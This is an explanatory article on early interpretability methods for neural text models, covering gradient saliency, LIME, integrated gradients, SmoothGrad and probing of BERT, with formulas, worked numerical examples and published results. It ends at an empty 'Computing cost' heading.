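# Early explainability methods for language models: saliency maps, LIME and probing of BERT

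## What these methods try to explain

Explainability methods for language models are techniques for finding out why a neural network that processes text gave a particular output, or what information about the text it holds. The need for them is fairly recent. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, recall that language software used to rest mostly on rules, decision trees, logistic regression and similar techniques whose workings a person can inspect. Neural networks displaced these because they worked better, but a person who inspects a network finds only a very large collection of learned numbers.

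Between about 2015 and 2021, researchers approached this problem in two ways. Some used gradients or a method called LIME to score how much each input word mattered to one prediction. Others trained small classifiers, called probes, to extract linguistic information from a network's internal vectors. Much of the later work focused on a single model, BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018.

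### One sentence through a classifier

For example, a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative might receive the sentence "The film was unwatchable". The steps below are those of BERT, as Devlin, Chang and colleagues describe it in *BERT* (2018). Other neural text classifiers differ in the details but go through much the same stages.

A network works on numbers, so the software first cuts the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which in BERT has 30,000 entries. Common words have their own entries, but the software splits rarer words into parts, so "unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". It also adds a classification marker before the text and a separator after it, which brings the total here to eight pieces.

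BERT then looks up each piece's embedding, which is one row of a large table and, in the smaller version of BERT, a vector of 768 numbers. Training sets these numbers, and nobody assigns a meaning to any one of them. BERT adds two more vectors to each embedding, one for the piece's position in the text and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text when the input is a pair.

Each layer then takes the whole row of eight vectors and computes eight new ones. BERT is a transformer, a type of network in which each layer mixes information between positions. The new vector for "film" draws on a weighted mixture of the vectors at all eight positions, a step called self-attention, and the layer then processes each position separately. Each vector that comes out is called a representation. The table entry for "film" is the same whether the text is about cinema or a film of oil on water,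 but its representation depends on the words around it. Papers on BERT tend to blur this difference. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) points out that "embedding" in those studies usually means the output of a layer.

After the last layer, the classifier takes the vector at the classification marker and multiplies it by a small matrix of weights, with one row for each label. This yields one number per label, the class score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

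$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of label $c$, and the sum runs over all the labels. If "negative" scores 2 and "positive" scores −1, the probability of "negative" is $e^2/(e^2+e^{-1})$, or about 0.95.

Anyone explaining a model's output has to choose between explaining a class's score and explaining its probability. Suppose a change of wording leaves the score for "negative" at 2 and lowers the score for "positive" to −3. The probability of "negative" rises to 0.99 although its score has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ran into this problem in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they searched for the image that best fitted a class. They maximised the class score, because lowering the other classes' scores can be enough to raise the probability.

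### What a gradient is

If raising the twelfth number in the embedding of "watch" by 0.01 raises the score for "negative" by 0.03, the score changes three times as fast as that number, a rate of 3. The rate for the next number might be −0.2, or close to zero. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for every number in the input. The review has eight pieces with 768 numbers each, so its gradient has 6,144 entries.

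Backpropagation, a central procedure in training neural networks, works backwards from the output through the layers and computes every rate of change in a single pass, so the numbers don't have to be changed one at a time. During training, it computes the rates for the model's weights, which the training software then adjusts. To explain an output, the same procedure computes the rates for the input while the weights stay fixed.

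Simonyan and colleagues interpreted large rates as marking the parts of the input that need to change least to move the score most. In a linear model, the rates equal the model's weights and are the same for every input. A deep network is nonlinear, so its gradient describes the score only close to the given input. Gradients are harder to interpret for text, because a word such as "film" can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter.

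### BERT

BERT stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers. The base model has 12 transformer layers and 110 million parameters, which are all the numbers it learns in training. The large model has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters.

BERT learns in two stages. In the first, pre-training, Devlin and colleagues trained the model on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They chose 15 percent of the word pieces at random, and the model had to predict each one from the context on both sides. (OpenAI's GPT, released around the same time, could use only the words to the left.) They replaced 80 percent of the chosen pieces with a mask marker and 10 percent with a random piece, and left the remaining 10 percent unchanged. They used this mixture because the mask marker never appears when people later use the model on real tasks. At the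 same time, they trained the model to judge whether one passage followed another in the source or came from somewhere else.

The second stage is fine-tuning. The user adds a new output layer for the task, such as the positive-or-negative layer above, and trains the whole model a little further on labelled examples. For each result in the paper, this took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's specialised processors. BERT set new records on eleven language tasks this way.

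The user can also keep BERT frozen, so that none of its parameters change, and feed its representations to a separate model. This approach matters more for probing. Devlin and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning on the task of finding names in text, scored by F1, a measure that combines the share of names a system finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Fine-tuning the base model gave 96.4 on the development data. A small separate network on top of the frozen representations from the last four layers scored 96.1, and the same network on the input embeddings alone scored 91.0.

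Most of what the task required was therefore already in the frozen vectors, and the layers had added something that the embeddings lacked. But the score of 91.0 is also a reason for caution, because it shows how well a trained add-on can do with very little help from BERT's layers, and this problem applies to every probe.

BERT was pre-trained only to fill in missing words and judge whether one passage followed another, without labels for names, nouns or sentence structure. Rogers and colleagues write that BERT clearly worked remarkably well, but that the reasons were much less clear. The studies that looked for those reasons became known as BERTology.

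### Two different questions

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) separates questions about a model's decisions from questions about its structure. Gradients and LIME address the first kind by trying to identify which parts of the input led to an output. Probes address the second by trying to identify which parts of the model hold which linguistic properties.

For the review above, a gradient method or LIME would give each word a score, perhaps 0.7 for "unwatchable" and 0.1 for "film". Shading each word by its score produces a saliency map. Gradient methods require access to the model's internals, while LIME needs only its inputs and outputs. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes words at random, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple surrogate model to the results. Danilevsky and colleagues call explanations of this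 kind local, because they concern one prediction on one input, and contrast them with global explanations, which describe how a model works whatever the input. They also note the concern that a surrogate may imitate a model's outputs through a completely different mechanism.

To build a probe, a researcher runs many sentences through the frozen model, collects the representation of every word at some layer, and trains a small classifier to predict a property of each word from those vectors, such as whether it is a noun or a verb. If the classifier does well on sentences it was not trained on, the vectors carry information about parts of speech in a form that a small classifier can extract. This does not explain any particular decision, such as how the model classified a film review.

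Neither answer can replace the other. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives the example of a translation system whose vectors contain the grammatical tree of the source sentence. The system does not necessarily use that tree to translate. Conversely, a high score for "unwatchable" does not show whether the model responded to the meaning of the word or just to a prefix that is common in bad reviews.

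### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince a reader even if it is wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as an invented example shows. A housing office trains a classifier to pick out urgent letters from tenants. Nearly all the urgent letters in its training data came from phones and ended with "Sent from my phone", so the classifier has learned to rely on that line. It marks a new letter urgent that reads, "The heating has failed and we have a newborn. Sent from my phone." An explanation tool highlights "heating has failed" and "newborn", and the clerk is satisfied because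 any sensible person would have picked those words. Yet the classifier still marks the letter urgent if someone deletes the highlighted words, and stops doing so if someone deletes the last line. The unfaithful explanation has done harm, because the office now trusts a classifier that will overlook the same emergency when it arrives on paper.

A faithful explanation would have highlighted "Sent from my phone", which is absurd enough to have alerted the clerk. Ribeiro and colleagues found a real classifier with a similar flaw. It sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". This matched the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class.

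Odd-looking explanations are not always informative. Lyu and colleagues point out that when an explanation highlights "the" and "a" in a film review, the model may really depend on those words, or it may depend on "awful" and the explanation may be wrong. Studying the highlighted text more closely will not show which is true. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

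They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Every explanation simplifies, so there will always be some input on which it departs from what the model does. A yes-or-no standard would therefore fail every method and help nobody choose between them. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. That question seems more useful, but it is also harder to answer. Four years later, Lyu and colleagues still found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, and tests for it often gave inconsistent results.

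In practice, many people don't test explanations for faithfulness. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed a small sample of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 71 percent had used feature attribution, which includes gradient scores and LIME. Nearly a quarter of all respondents had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

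### From image maps to BERTology

Saliency maps came to text from computer vision. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues took a network trained on 1.2 million photographs and computed the gradient of its class score with respect to each pixel, expecting the largest gradients to fall on the object in the picture. They credited a similar technique from 2010. *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, 2014) applied the idea to film reviews, scoring whole sentences as well as words and keeping the top sentences as an automatic summary. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) then used gradients on recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and were then standard for text.

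The first probing studies may also date from 2015, according to Belinkov. Those studies examined fixed word embeddings, which represent a word the same way in every context. LIME followed in February 2016 and BERT in October 2018, so all three approaches are older than BERT, the model researchers would use them on most. In 2020, Rogers and colleagues surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT. Much of Belinkov's review, published a year later, covers the shortcomings of probes.

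Today's generative models write one word piece at a time. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each step as a classification over the vocabulary, so any of the older scoring methods can be applied to it. But each new piece then becomes input for the next. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) scored the inputs behind a model's answers to 120 questions, and the model's own earlier output received 29 percent of the total, compared with 25 percent for the question. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google now uses probes on the internal vectors of its Gemini models to help detect misuse.

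## Gradient saliency: scoring words by the output's sensitivity

Gradient saliency approximates a neural network near one input as a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. This works because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough distance, and the gradient gives its slope there.

Let $e$ be the embeddings of all the words in a text, joined end to end into one long vector, and let $S(e)$ be the score of one class. Close to the actual input $e_0$, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

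$$S(e) \approx S(e_0) + w \cdot (e - e_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial e}\right|_{e_0}$$

The dot multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. The terms that do not depend on $e$ form a constant, $b = S(e_0) - w \cdot e_0$, which leaves

$$S(e) \approx w \cdot e + b$$

Li and colleagues adopted this approximation from Simonyan and colleagues and used the absolute value of each entry of $w$ to measure how much the corresponding input entry contributes to the decision. The main difficulty with the method is that this value may not measure contribution.

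### From a sentence to word scores

First, the model processes the text in a forward pass and computes its class scores. The user then picks one number to explain. Li and colleagues picked the score of the correct class. Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019), in the software toolkit *AllenNLP Interpret*, used the class the model predicted because they wanted to explain what the model did. The two choices differ only when the model is wrong, which are often the cases people most want to understand.

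With two classes and a probability that depends on a single score, taking the gradient of the probability instead of the score multiplies every entry by the same factor, so the order of the words stays the same. With three or more classes, the gradient of the probability also includes the gradients of the other classes' scores, so the order can change. Some software takes the gradient of the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The loss falls as the predicted class becomes more likely, so Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov put a minus sign in front of its gradient in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020).

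One backward pass then quickly gives the gradient for the whole text. For one example on a single graphics card, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, measured 0.027 seconds for the backward pass and 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. The obvious alternative, blanking out the words one at a time, takes a separate forward pass for every word.

Each word now has a gradient vector with as many dimensions as its embedding, or three such vectors if BERT splits the word into three pieces. A saliency map needs a single number per word, and researchers have never agreed on how to compute it.

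### Length or dot product

One option is to take the length of the word's gradient vector: square the entries, add them up and take the square root. The other is to take the dot product of the gradient with the word's own embedding, a method known as gradient times input. For word $i$, with gradient $w_i$ and embedding $e_i$, the two scores are

$$\text{length}_i = \lVert w_i \rVert, \qquad \text{dot product}_i = w_i \cdot e_i$$

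Suppose a classifier labels a review "negative", and its embeddings have only two dimensions. The figures for two of the words might be:

| Word | Gradient | Embedding | Length | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | (0.6, −0.8) | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| film | (0.3, 0.4) | (−1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For "dull", the gradient's length is $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1.0$ and its dot product with the embedding is $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$. For "film", the length is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$ and the dot product is $-0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5$. "Dull" is the more important word by length, but "film" is more important by dot product. The two embeddings are equally long, so the ranking changes entirely because of the angle between each gradient and its embedding. The gradient of "dull" is larger but nearly at right angles to its embedding, while the gradient of "film" is more closely aligned with its embedding.

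*Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) derives the dot product from the way a network looks up words. The lookup is equivalent to multiplying the embedding table by a list that has a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. The dot product equals the rate at which the score changes with that 1, so it measures how the score responds when the whole embedding shrinks or grows slightly.

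If the straight-line approximation held all the way down to zero, replacing the embedding of "dull" with a vector of zeros would lower the score by 0.4. The dot product is therefore a quick estimate of the effect of blanking out a word. But zeros are a questionable stand-in for a missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained to write text from left to right never learned to treat zero embeddings as an absence of information.

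Unlike the dot product, the gradient's length can't be negative, so it shows how strongly the score reacts to changes in a word but not whether the word counts for or against the class. Under the linear approximation, a word with a positive dot product raises the score, and a word with a negative one lowers it. If "film" had the same gradient but an embedding of (1, −2), the gradient's length would still be 0.5, but the dot product would be −0.5. Some versions of the method take the absolute value of the dot product and lose the sign.

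In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) scored words by the squared length of the gradient, which can't show whether a word counts for or against a class. The scores separated words with strong content from words with little, but did not distinguish praise from criticism. For the class "very negative", "thrilling" scored comparatively high in a sentence that called a film "neither as romantic nor as thrilling as it should be". Across 2,210 test sentences, the highest-scoring words for "very positive" included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", while the lowest-scoring words included "into" and "that".

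The dot product isn't necessarily better. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example of the two scores disagreeing, from a BERT classifier of film reviews. "Eastwood" had the highest score in its sentence by gradient length and the lowest by dot product, so a developer who suspected the model of relying on names would have found evidence both for and against it.

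To test which score to trust, they added artificial reviews to the training data in which one or two special tokens fixed the label, and confirmed that the models had learned this shortcut. They then measured how often each score ranked the special tokens highest. For BERT, the share was at least 0.99 for the length score on seven of nine datasets, but never above 0.59 for the dot product. For an older recurrent network, the dot product did better on seven of the nine. Each result came from a single training run. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, wrote that both scores work well for interpretation, which seems too generous given how much the results depend on the model.

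### The heatmaps of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues compared three recurrent networks. The simplest updates a single internal vector as it reads each word. The LSTM adds gates that control how much old information it keeps and how much new information it lets in, and the bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions. All three used vectors of 60 numbers.

They trained the networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. It has sentiment labels for whole sentences and for the 215,154 phrases within them. With five labels, from very negative to very positive, the simple network classified 42.9 percent of whole sentences correctly, the LSTM 46.9 percent and the bidirectional LSTM 48.8 percent. With two labels, accuracy ranged from 85.0 to 87.8 percent.

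The heatmaps for these networks have a row for each word, with a cell for each of the word's 60 dimensions, shaded by the absolute value of the gradient. Li and colleagues did not combine each row into a single number. For "I hate the movie", all three networks had high saliency at "hate". The simple network also had a fair amount of saliency at other words, the LSTM had less, and the bidirectional LSTM had almost none. When they added that the speaker saw the movie last night, "hate" still stood out, but the simple network again had too much saliency at words unrelated to sentiment.

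They suggested that the gates in the LSTMs filter out less relevant words. This is plausible and fits the accuracy figures. But it assumes that the heatmaps show what the networks relied on, and their next example gives a reason to doubt that.

Li and colleagues gave the simple network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", and it correctly labeled the sentence very negative. But its heatmap showed saliency only on the second clause and none on "I hate the movie", which would suggest to a reader that the label was positive. When the network was given only "though the plot is interesting", it confidently answered positive. The first clause must therefore have decided the full sentence's label, despite having no saliency.

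The other two heatmaps looked more sensible. The LSTM's emphasised the first clause, and the bidirectional LSTM's highlighted both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting". Li and colleagues considered whether the simple network's gradient had vanished. In a recurrent network, the gradient has to pass back through every later word to reach "hate", and it can shrink at each step. But the label showed that the network was still using the first clause. They concluded that first derivatives only roughly approximate each word's contribution and may not be enough for highly nonlinear models.

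### Sensitivity is not contribution

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) distinguishes two quantities that are often both called "importance". Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes. Saliency, as the paper uses the term, is the effect that the word actually present has on the prediction. The length of the gradient measures sensitivity, and the dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding is an attempt to measure saliency.

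An addition task shows the difference between the plain gradient and its dot product with the input. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained small LSTMs to add two numbers hidden in a longer sequence. Each position held a pair of values. At the two relevant positions, the first value was the number to add. At all the others, the first value was zero and the second was an irrelevant number. A network that has learned the task perfectly adds up all the first values. Raising any of them by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, so the gradient has a length of 1 at every position, even those that contributed nothing. The dot product equals the hidden numbers at their two positions and zero elsewhere. In the experiment, the dot product correlated perfectly with the hidden numbers, while the plain gradient did so poorly that Arras and colleagues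 left it out of their results.

Addition is linear, so its gradient is the same for large changes as for small ones. Real sentences bring a second problem, called saturation. The word "hate" may push a network so far towards "very negative" that making it slightly weaker or stronger makes no difference. The gradient at "hate" is then close to zero, even though the word decided the label. Taking the dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding doesn't help, because the result is usually still near zero. Integrated gradients was designed to address this problem.

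Gradients measure the effect of changes that never occur in real text. Adding 0.01 to one of the numbers in the embedding of "hate" produces a vector that belongs to no word, not a milder synonym. Han and colleagues call gradients faithful by construction, but only locally. Gradients do show how the loss responds to a slight change in an embedding, but they aren't guaranteed to show the effect of replacing or deleting a word, which is what people usually have in mind when they ask whether it mattered.

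HotFlip, a method that Wallace and colleagues include in their toolkit, uses the gradient to search for replacements that do exist. It estimates the effect of each possible swap as

$$\Delta S \approx w_i \cdot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

If "lively" had the embedding (−1, 1), putting it in place of "dull" in the example above would change the score by about $0.6 \times (-3) + (-0.8) \times 0 = -1.8$. The real change could be quite different, because the approximation is reliable only close to the original word's embedding, so the software has to run the model again to check. In one demonstration, a review ended by recommending a story "to anyone", and changing "anyone" to "inadequate" turned the prediction from positive to negative. The model was sensitive at that position, but to a change no reviewer would make. Finding such changes helps someone looking for weaknesses in a model,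 but it does little to explain why the original review was classified as positive.

### Predicting the next word

For a model that generates text, the score to explain is the one it gives the next word or word piece. The backward pass computes the gradient of that score with respect to every earlier word or piece. Explaining a whole answer means repeating this for each piece the model wrote.

Li and colleagues did something similar in 2015 with a network that read a sentence and then reproduced it word by word. When the next word was "hate", saliency in the input was concentrated around "hate". Later in the sentence, the input mattered less and the words already written mattered more. When the network reached "boring", saliency was higher at "plot" and "is", which it had just produced, than at "boring" in the input.

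Gradient scores are harder to interpret when a model chooses among tens of thousands of vocabulary entries than when a classifier chooses between two labels. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2, an early generative model from OpenAI, the text "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word helps explain why the next word was a verb ending in "-ing", but not why the verb was "barking".

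Their solution was to compare two possible continuations, by taking the gradient of the difference between their scores:

$$\nabla_{e_i}\left(S_{\text{barking}} - S_{\text{crying}}\right)$$

The contrastive scores picked out "dog" when the alternative word was "crying" and "stop" when it was "walking". Another test used sentences where grammar determines which earlier word should matter. For example, "teenagers" should matter for the choice between "themselves" and "herself". The contrastive scores generally matched the grammar better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. This shows that the contrastive scores agree with what a linguist would expect, but GPT-2 may sometimes have relied on other words.

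Liu and colleagues compared the scores on six more recent models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring pieces to zero and measured how far the probability of the right next piece fell. They did this for two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German to English. Length and dot product each did better in six of the twelve combinations of model and task. Length did better in all four LLaMA comparisons and the dot product in all four for Qwen, while the Gemma results depended on the task. As with BERT and the older recurrent networks, a user can't choose between the scores without testing them on the model in question.

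Liu and colleagues considered the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary, rather than for just two words as Yin and Neubig had. Scores based on how far a word shifts that whole distribution, or how confident the model is, beat the established gradient methods in ten of the twelve combinations, although the test measured the probability of only one vocabulary item. Liu and colleagues explain that words that shift the whole distribution tend to be the ones that the likely predictions depend on. These scores still treat the network as linear near the input. Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, tried to overcome this limit by adding second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes, and reported more faithful scores than existing methods on several generative models.

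## Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

An output can depend heavily on an input number and still have a gradient of zero there. A function of a single number is enough to show this:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, and so is the gradient times the input, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. This problem, called saturation, can also leave a decisive word like "hate" with a score near zero.

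Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this function to motivate a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a reference input, which stands for an absence of information and which most papers call the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. The score of each input number is the average gradient along the line, multiplied by the distance that number has moved. For an input $x$ and a reference input $x'$, the score of number $i$ is

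$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the line covered so far. In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m} (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. The sum gets close to this score if it has enough steps. Five steps give 0.8, because only two of the five points (0.4 and 0.8) fall in the first half. With 101 steps, the sum is 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough for real networks.

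When the input is text, all the embeddings move along the line together, and a word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. With a reference input of all zeros and a single step, the formula reduces to the gradient times the input.

### The axioms

Nobody knows the true word scores of a network, so Sundararajan and colleagues could not check their method against them. They instead proposed conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable method should meet. In plain words, the main ones are:

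- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference input differ in only one number and give different outputs, that number gets a score other than zero. A number that never affects the output gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however different they are inside.
- Linearity: if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
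- Symmetry: if swapping two input numbers never changes the output, and the two are equal in both the input and the reference input, they get equal scores.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the output for the input minus the output for the reference input.

The plain gradient fails the sensitivity condition, as the example shows. Integrated gradients meets all five.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at fraction $\alpha$ of the line. Every input number is moving at once, so the rate at which the output changes is the sum of their separate effects:

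$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is the total change in output, $f(x) - f(x')$. Integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores, so if the computed scores don't add up to the change in output, the calculation needs more steps.

The same proof works for a curved path, although the individual scores may differ. Symmetry is the usual reason for preferring a straight path. Several other sets of axioms lead to the straight path, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that each derivation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that meeting such axioms does not guarantee a useful explanation. In particular, the user must still choose the reference input.

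### How the reference input changes the scores

Suppose the function is $f = x_1 x_2$ and the input is (1, 1), so the output is 1. Integrated gradients increases both numbers from 0 to 1 at the same rate. The gradient for $x_1$ equals $x_2$, which averages 0.5 along the way, and the gradient for $x_2$ equals $x_1$, which also averages 0.5. Each number therefore gets a score of 0.5.

When the path starts from (0, 1), only $x_1$ changes. Its gradient is 1 throughout, so it gets a score of 1, while $x_2$ stays fixed and gets 0. The output again rises from 0 to 1, and the scores again add up to that increase.

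Both results are correct. The first explains why the output at (1, 1) differs from the output at (0, 0), and the second explains why it differs from the output at (0, 1). But a saliency map normally shows only the scores, not the baseline, so a reader who saw the second result would probably conclude that $x_2$ did not matter.

Any input number that equals its reference value gets a score of zero. Wang and colleagues note that if the reference input is a black picture, the method can't properly highlight a black object. They also describe expected gradients, a variant that averages the scores over many reference inputs. Averaging the two results above would give $x_1$ a score of 0.75 and $x_2$ a score of 0.25, but the user still has to decide which reference inputs to include.

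### What counts as an empty text

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended embeddings of all zeros as the reference input for text. Others have used the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, or the embedding of the padding token, which is added to short texts to make every text in a batch the same length. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) recommends the mask token where a model has one, because the model learned in pre-training to treat it as a missing word. This argument is good for pre-trained BERT but weaker for a classifier built on it, since fine-tuning normally uses no mask tokens.

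The choice can matter a great deal. Bastings and colleagues included integrated gradients in their test with artificial shortcuts, where a special token determined the label. The table shows how often the method ranked that token highest in its text when they used it to explain BERT's class score.

| Reference input | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
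| Zeros | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Mask token | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Padding token | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

On the long reviews, a developer would almost always have found the shortcut with the mask token as the reference, but would usually have missed it with the padding token. On the short reviews, however, the padding token gave the best results. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 barely changed the results. With the zero reference, integrated gradients gave the same figures as the gradient times the input, so averaging along the line gained nothing in this test.

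Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, found much smaller differences between reference inputs. Their model was based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and rated how strongly a text expressed agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They removed the highest-scoring words, or kept only those, and measured how the rating changed. Zeros, padding and the average embedding did about equally well, while the mask token was slightly but consistently worse. They chose zeros, partly because the model generally rated that input closest to zero, which makes the word scores add up to roughly the text's rating.

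The two studies used different models and different tests, so they don't directly contradict each other. Bastings and colleagues had the advantage of knowing which token the model relied on. But neither study supports a single best choice for all models, and anyone publishing integrated gradients scores should state which reference input they used.

### Paths through real words

The straight path from the baseline to the input causes another problem for text. Darkening a photograph halfway to black still gives a photograph, but the vector halfway between zeros and the embedding of "unwatchable" does not correspond to any word. The model was not trained on such vectors, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it handles language.

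Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, proposed a path that bends towards the embeddings of real words. Their only restriction is that each number in the embedding must move in one direction, from its reference value to its actual value. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) describes one way to build such a path. The method takes evenly spaced points on the straight line, finds the nearest vocabulary word to each, and adjusts any numbers that would move in the wrong direction. The adjusted points may not match real words exactly, but they should be nearer to them than the points on the straight line were.

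Aghababaei and colleagues left this approach out of their comparison. It requires a lot of computation, and they noted that Sanyal and Ren's own results showed no consistent improvement on RoBERTa.

Standard integrated gradients changes all the words at once, so the model never receives a partly formed word in its proper context. Sequential integrated gradients instead moves one word at a time from the mask token to its actual embedding and keeps the others at their true values. This loses completeness. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), moving each number from 0 to 1 while keeping the other at 1 gives both a score of 1, so the scores total 2 although the output is only 1. Aghababaei and colleagues found that the sequential version took about ten times as long on short tweets and improved results on only one of their two measures, and only for texts of up to ten tokens.

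### SmoothGrad

Gradients can also be noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) changed a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. The network still classified it correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated sharply as the photograph changed. A saliency map made from one gradient may therefore reflect incidental details of the exact input.

Their solution was to add random noise to the input many times and average the gradients of the noisy copies. For a text with embeddings $e$ and a class score $S$, this gives

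$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla S(e + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $n$ is the number of copies and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. For images, Smilkov and colleagues got good results with noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, because they had no correct answers to compare them with.

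SmoothGrad needs no reference input, but it does not solve saturation. At $x = 2$ in the first example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would almost never produce a copy below 1, so nearly every gradient in the average would still be zero. Much stronger noise would produce copies on the slope, but they would no longer resemble the input. Even moderate noise can push pixels outside their valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that this adds noise to the map. Text has a similar problem, since an embedding with random noise added does not correspond to any word.

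In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) applied both methods to models that predict the next word. One test measured how often the highest-scoring noun agreed in number with the verb form the model had chosen. For a transformer reading newspaper sentences, the share was 55 percent with ordinary gradients, 73 percent with integrated gradients and 84 percent with SmoothGrad. Both methods made the scores more plausible by this test, though not necessarily more faithful to the model's computation.

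They also replaced words with similar ones, such as "nun" with "woman", and checked whether the scores stayed the same. On one set of sentences about people of different genders, SmoothGrad made the transformer's scores more stable, raising the average correlation between the two sets of scores from 0.55 to 0.78. It made the scores less stable for a type of recurrent network called a QRNN, lowering the correlation from 0.57 to 0.18.

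### Computing cost

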